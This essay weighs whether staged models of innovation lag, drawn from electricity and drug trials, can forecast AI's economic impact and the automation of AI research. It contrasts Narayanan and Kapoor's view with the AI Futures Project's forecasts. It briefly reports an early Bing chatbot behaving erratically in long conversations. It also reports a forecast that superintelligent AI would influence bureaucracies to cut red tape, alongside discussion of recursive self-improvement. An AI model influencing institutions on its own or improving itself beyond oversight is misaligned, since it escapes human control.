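A boundary between stages is real if something keeps the later stage from starting. By that test, several familiar divisions in AI are only labels, and not all of the strongest boundaries fall between Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages.

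| Boundary | What the later stage has to wait for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| From method to product | A model that works well enough | Real at the start, then a label while research continues |
| From research to staff use | The company's safety review | Real for each model, but the company sets the rule |
| From staff use to public release | A further review and more tests | Real for each model, but the company mostly sets the rule |
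| From release back to training | Nothing | A label |
| From product to safety-critical use | Evidence of reliability, and often official permission | Real, and possibly years long |
| From adoption to diffusion | Nothing, once some people have adopted | A label |
| From use to the next method | Information that only use can provide | Real in some fields and weak in others |

An AI product needs a working model, so no one could have sold ChatGPT in 1986. But a company can build a product before research on models is finished, and replace the model inside it later. Some research therefore had to come before the first chatbots, but research in the following years continued while people used them.

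A separate testing stage is harder to avoid before safety-critical use, because a hospital can't learn from a laboratory score how often a sepsis tool will fail on its patients. More computing power won't help unless the developer can simulate the hospital accurately. Someone has to run the tool there and see which patients develop sepsis, and a cautious hospital will do this before letting doctors rely on the results.

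AI differs most from one field to another in the last row of the table. AlphaZero's developers didn't need chess players to tell them whether a move had worked, while Waymo's needed to test on real streets. Software development has elements of both. A program can run thousands of tests on new code in minutes, so an AI model can learn a lot about programming without waiting for customers. But it may take months of use to find out whether the finished software suits the people who work with it.

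## What do overlapping stages imply for AI timelines?

The staging argument has four premises:

1. Past technologies took decades to get from a concept to mature use.
2. Those decades are the sum of the stages that each technology went through.
3. AI, or some idea that AI still lacks, is at an early stage.
4. The remaining stages will take as long as they did in the past.

If all four are true, AI is decades away from transforming the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor reach much the same conclusion without adding up stage lengths, though a reader could easily use their scheme to do so. The legal scholar Paul Ohm comes close in a 2026 review for the online law journal Jotwell. On his reading of their work, most advances in generative AI so far count as invention, with a little innovation, and much more innovation and diffusion must happen before anyone can build artificial general intelligence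 (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can.

### Did past technologies take decades?

Narayanan and Kapoor cite Paul David, who found that electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factories that switched to electricity gained little until their owners changed the layout to fit production lines. Owners also had to give workers more autonomy and hire and train them differently, and they could only learn how to make these changes by trying things out.

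*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that this is the wrong comparison and that AI is more like search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread within years. The essay adds that earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on their thoughts, whereas AI can do some of the thinking.

The faster examples cover a different part of the lag, so they don't refute the premise. Smartphones relied on phone networks and an internet that engineers had spent decades building, and a technology can spread quickly without raising productivity. But these examples show how fast a technology can spread when most of the infrastructure already exists, and AI can use the same networks.

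Ohm thinks the burden of proof falls on anyone who expects AI to differ from every earlier technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this reasoning, taken to its limit, would rule out any change larger than those people have already seen. This is a fair warning, but Ohm only needs to treat history as a starting point, which evidence about AI can outweigh.

### Do the decades add up from stages?

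The weakest premise is that the stages happen one after another, so that their lengths can be added. Factory owners used electric power throughout the 40 years that electrification took, and they learned from using it how to design better factories. Narayanan and Kapoor say that innovation and diffusion form a feedback loop, which took several decades for electricity, computers and the internet. They can therefore stop adding the stages together and still expect AI's effects to arrive slowly.

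A forecaster who treats the innovation lag as a sum of separate stages can say that AI has finished one of four stages and has three left, each with a typical length. This doesn't work if the stages repeat in a loop, because nobody can infer from the history of electricity how many rounds AI has left or how long they will take.

### Is AI still at an early stage?

By late 2026 AI was well past the early stages of invention and product development. Narayanan wrote in a September 2026 post that many companies and teams had basically reached the point where AI writes all of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from copying snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

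Well-informed people on both sides had expected less. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. All five expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The Navier–Stokes result is hard to reconcile with that expectation, although mathematics may not count as science and people chose the problem.

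Diffusion is less advanced. Only about a tenth of American firms told the Census Bureau in August 2025 that they used AI to produce goods or services. The premise is therefore roughly right about diffusion and wrong about invention, as we would expect when stages overlap.

A defender can restate the premise to concern an idea AI still lacks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. In the researchers' first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers produced by frontier agents. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with improved models.

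This version is hard to test because nobody can assign a stage to an idea that no one has had yet. There may also be no single missing idea. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, doubt that one breakthrough would let AI learn from a few examples in every context. Or existing methods may improve enough that no new idea is needed. Narayanan accepts that the agents' weaknesses in creativity and judgment could disappear in the near future.

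### Will the remaining stages take as long as before?

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious ones, such as hospitals and courts. Doctors started using ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to buy a good sepsis tool. In one study the essay cites, 76 percent of doctors used it for clinical decisions. In another, from 2024, AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The essay attributes this to AI being general and, in some ways, similar to people. A lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal, so it fits easily into how a firm already works.

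Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The two surveys of doctors almost certainly measured different things, and both are old, so neither reliably shows how much doctors rely on AI.

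The paralegal comparison also supports the AI Futures Project's argument less than it seems to. Electric power went into existing factories too, but owners gained little until they changed the layout. Software companies may be repeating the pattern. According to Narayanan, developers release software moderately faster when AI writes nearly all their code, but it is unclear whether their users are better off. Still, a software team can try a new way of working within a month, without the expense of rebuilding a factory. Even if firms must reorganize to benefit from AI, it needn't take them 40 years.

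Some later stages include required steps that faster research doesn't remove. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. The company announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial on September 9, 2026, and it calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Even if AI had designed the drug in an afternoon, patients would still have to take it long enough to show whether it helps, and regulators would still have to review the results.

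Faster discovery still helps when the final trial takes as long as before, because the trial can't start until there is a drug to test. Each year saved before the trial brings approval a year closer. Suppose discovery and early testing of a drug take two years instead of eight, while the final trial and review still take four. The total falls from twelve years to six, but no further improvement in discovery could bring it below four.

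People can also shorten the stage that is the bottleneck. Kapoor and colleagues say that after finding a bottleneck such as clinical trials, analysts should ask whether computer simulations or different regulatory institutions could make testing faster. So even people who expect slow diffusion don't treat the historical length of a stage as fixed. The COVID-19 vaccine trials showed that governments and companies can nearly eliminate the pauses between trials, though they still had to wait for enough volunteers to fall ill.

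### An idea from 2027

Suppose that AI does need a new idea, and that somebody has it at the start of 2027. Suppose it then goes through the same stages as the imaginary 25-year technology, with six years of research, five of engineering, four of scale-up and ten of adoption. The table shows when each stage would start if the stages ran in strict sequence, if they overlapped as before, and if they overlapped and the scale-up capacity already existed.

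| Event | Strict sequence | Overlap | Overlap and existing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research starts | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Engineering starts | 2033 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Scale-up starts | 2038 | 2032 | Not needed |
| First use | 2042 | 2034 | 2032 |
| Full adoption | 2052 | 2044 | 2042 |

The stage lengths and offsets are invented to illustrate the method and are not a forecast. A real idea might need no separate engineering stage, or might never work.

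For AI, scale-up would mostly mean building data centers and finding a way to reach customers. AI companies already have both for their current models. A new method that runs on the same chips could use them immediately, but one that needed a different kind of chip might have to wait for new factories. In the overlapping case, existing capacity saves only two years, because first use comes two years after scale-up starts. If the stages ran in strict sequence, it would save the full four years and bring first use forward to 2038.

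If AI makes both research and engineering ten times faster, then with overlap and existing capacity, the offsets before first use shrink from three years and two years to about four months and two months. First use comes in mid-2027 instead of 2032, and full adoption comes in mid-2037, because adoption still takes ten years. Almost the whole lag is then adoption, so further gains in research speed hardly affect when the technology is widely used, though they matter a great deal for when it first exists.

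### When early use saves time, and when it costs time

ChatGPT already had an enormous number of users when OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, so this existing capacity removed the wait for distribution. But according to the guide, fewer than 1 percent of users used the models on any given day almost a year after their release. Use rose dramatically only after OpenAI changed the product so that GPT-5 switched to a thinking model automatically.

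Early use adds delay when it exposes faults that people then have to repair. If each repair again halts adoption for three years and has a 40 percent chance of being followed by another fault, the overlapping schedule reaches full adoption in 2046 on average. With an 80 percent chance, the average is 2056, four years later than under the strict sequence. But if only use could reveal the faults, the strict sequence would also be delayed, to 2064.

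Narayanan and Kapoor's examples include faults that more testing could have caught and faults that only use reveals. Epic's sepsis tool treated an antibiotic prescription as a sign of sepsis, but doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so the tool was partly detecting cases they had already spotted. Examining the tool's inputs could have revealed this mistake before any hospital used it. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to chat for more than a few turns. Longer test conversations would probably have revealed that too. Better testing, perhaps by AI, could remove many faults like these without waiting for users to find them. Self-driving cars are a better example of a technology that needed real-world use, because nobody can list in advance everything that happens on a street.

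Developers may also be able to get some of the data they need only from people using their products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that developers will have to learn organizations' unwritten knowledge separately in each industry, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organization. Privacy rules limit how much they can share between customers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* makes the related point that a lack of data could slow down AI that builds better AI. If developers can get the data only from users, they can't finish the research before releasing a product. Releasing an imperfect product early is then the quickest route, even though it leads to years of corrections.

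### Where the two sides disagree about feedback

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow feedback in self-driving car development to safety, which limited how much developers could expand testing from one round to the next. They expect similarly slow feedback wherever errors have serious consequences and developers can't easily simulate the work.

The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. It argues that AI has needed far more practice because it learns less from each example. The group sees no reason why AI should continue to learn less efficiently than people, or stop improving once it matches them. People already have a few hundred million conversations with ChatGPT a day, and an AI that learned more from each example might learn a great deal from them.

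This answer is good on learning but weaker on checking. A more efficient learner needs fewer rounds of feedback, but each round still lasts until the result appears, which may take seconds for code and years for a drug. A car that learned to drive in twenty hours might also have a rare fault that shows up only after a very large number of miles or in an excellent simulation. People don't always insist on that much evidence, since they let teenagers drive after a short test.

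The joint statement gives the clearest account of the disagreement. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work autonomously at least as well as top humans. Until then, automating one part of AI research leaves some other part as the bottleneck. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can develop it in a lab, for example by making language models larger. They think it will require a feedback loop with the real world, which limits how fast it can be developed. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

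Both sides expect feedback, but in different places. The AI Futures Project expects the important feedback loop to run between models and AI research inside a few companies, which can use their newest models immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to run through products and the people who use them. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would barely delay the most capable AI if the AI Futures Project is right, but could delay it if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because AI would become capable partly through use in such places.

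METR's findings give limited support to the AI Futures Project, since Anthropic's progress sped up without waiting for the rest of the economy. However, METR measured well-specified tasks, and it is still unclear whether skill at those tasks carries over to work whose results take months to appear. *Lab vs. Life* reports the suggestion that an AI with superhuman coding ability might have developed general skills and so need little feedback in other fields.

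Narayanan and Kapoor could lose this argument and still be right about the economy, because they place the obstacles to deployment outside AI systems. They acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives, with AI systems repeatedly building better successors. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) similarly defends the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to overcome the outside obstacles too, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That might shorten the regulator's review of rentosertib, but patients' lungs would still take as long to respond to the drug.

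### Three milestones

Much of the disagreement about AI timelines comes from treating three events as one: AI automating AI research, AI becoming available for most work, and AI being used throughout the economy. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly distinguishes the views that self-improvement, superintelligence and transformation of the world are imminent. Many people in AI safety hold all three views, but someone can accept one and doubt the others.

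Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast the first two milestones for the AI Futures Project. They consider an AI researcher superhuman roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November 2026 they all expected this in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

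METR's report was the biggest reason for these dates. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large acceleration from AI by November 2026. The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which research to pursue, gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that employees report gave mid-2028. Their main model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

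Such forecasts can change a lot in a short time. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) put near-complete automation of AI research about five years later. It also criticized an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model, in which changing a single parameter could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The parameter determined whether the length of the tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged this weakness and switched its preferred method to one based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

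These forecasts may be wrong, but a historical lag to economy-wide use can't correct them. Edison's power station worked on the day it opened, and electricity then took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity. Anyone who used that lag to predict when a power station would first work would have been wrong by decades. Similarly, AI could automate AI research while most firms have barely changed. That milestone requires adoption by only a few companies, which build the models themselves, have skilled staff and face little regulation. The whole economy doesn't have to reorganize first, though wide use can still help by bringing in revenue to pay for computing power.

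The first milestone may not lead quickly to the second. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI's contribution to its own development is real but won't produce a fast takeoff. Narayanan expects that even if AI takes over every task people can specify, people will still have to do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to formalize. Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated the company's research and development supports him a little, since the highest level was still at zero in September 2026. Lifland and colleagues extended the chart's trends and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. The chart can't resolve their disagreement, which is about whether people will still be needed once those trends reach their end.

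There is another gap, between AI that can do most work and an economy that uses it. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political opposition among the things that take time even if models improve quickly. Some of this work can begin before the models are ready. A firm that has already reorganized its work around one model may be able to switch to a better one in days.

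Some effects of AI may come quickly even if its use spreads slowly through the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out that an attacker can cause harm with AI without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. A long lag before AI raises productivity is therefore no reason to expect a long lag before it enables cyberattacks.

### Using whole lags instead

A forecaster who doubts that innovation lags can be divided into stages can use the whole lag of an earlier technology. The simplest version takes the nearly 40 years from Edison's power station to visible productivity gains and applies them to AI. Because this total already includes any waiting, overlap and rework, the forecaster doesn't have to decide where development ended or whether two stages overlapped. It also avoids counting overlapping time twice, which can happen when stage durations are added together.

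A forecaster who leaves out the stages and uses a single forty-year lag still has to choose a starting date. Forty years from the 1986 backpropagation paper is 2026, the present. Counting from AlexNet gives 2052, from the transformer 2057, and from ChatGPT's release 2062. ChatGPT is probably the closest match to a power station that sold electricity to the public, although companies had been using neural networks in products for decades. These dates span 36 years, which is far more than any uncertainty the forecaster removed by leaving out the stages.

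The choice of technology matters just as much. Enos's lags from invention to first use ran from one year to 79, so a single case is a poor guide. A collection of cases shows how wide the range is, but someone has to choose the cases. Narayanan and Kapoor would include electricity and the internet, while their critic would include smartphones and search engines. Both would be choosing from technologies that succeeded, which leaves out any whose lags haven't ended.

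A whole lag also gives a forecaster no way to account for what has changed. Suppose the forecaster learns that data centers for a new AI method already exist, or that AI has made research ten times faster. They could use a list of stages and offsets to estimate roughly how many years this saves, as in the 2027 example, but with only the number 40 they would have to guess how much to subtract. The same problem arises with a gate such as drug trials. If regulators halved the length of trials, the total lag from older drugs would be out of date, but a forecaster couldn't tell from that total by how much.

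The whole innovation lags of earlier technologies may not be a suitable guide to timelines for AI that automates AI research, because none of those technologies took over most of the research on its own successors.
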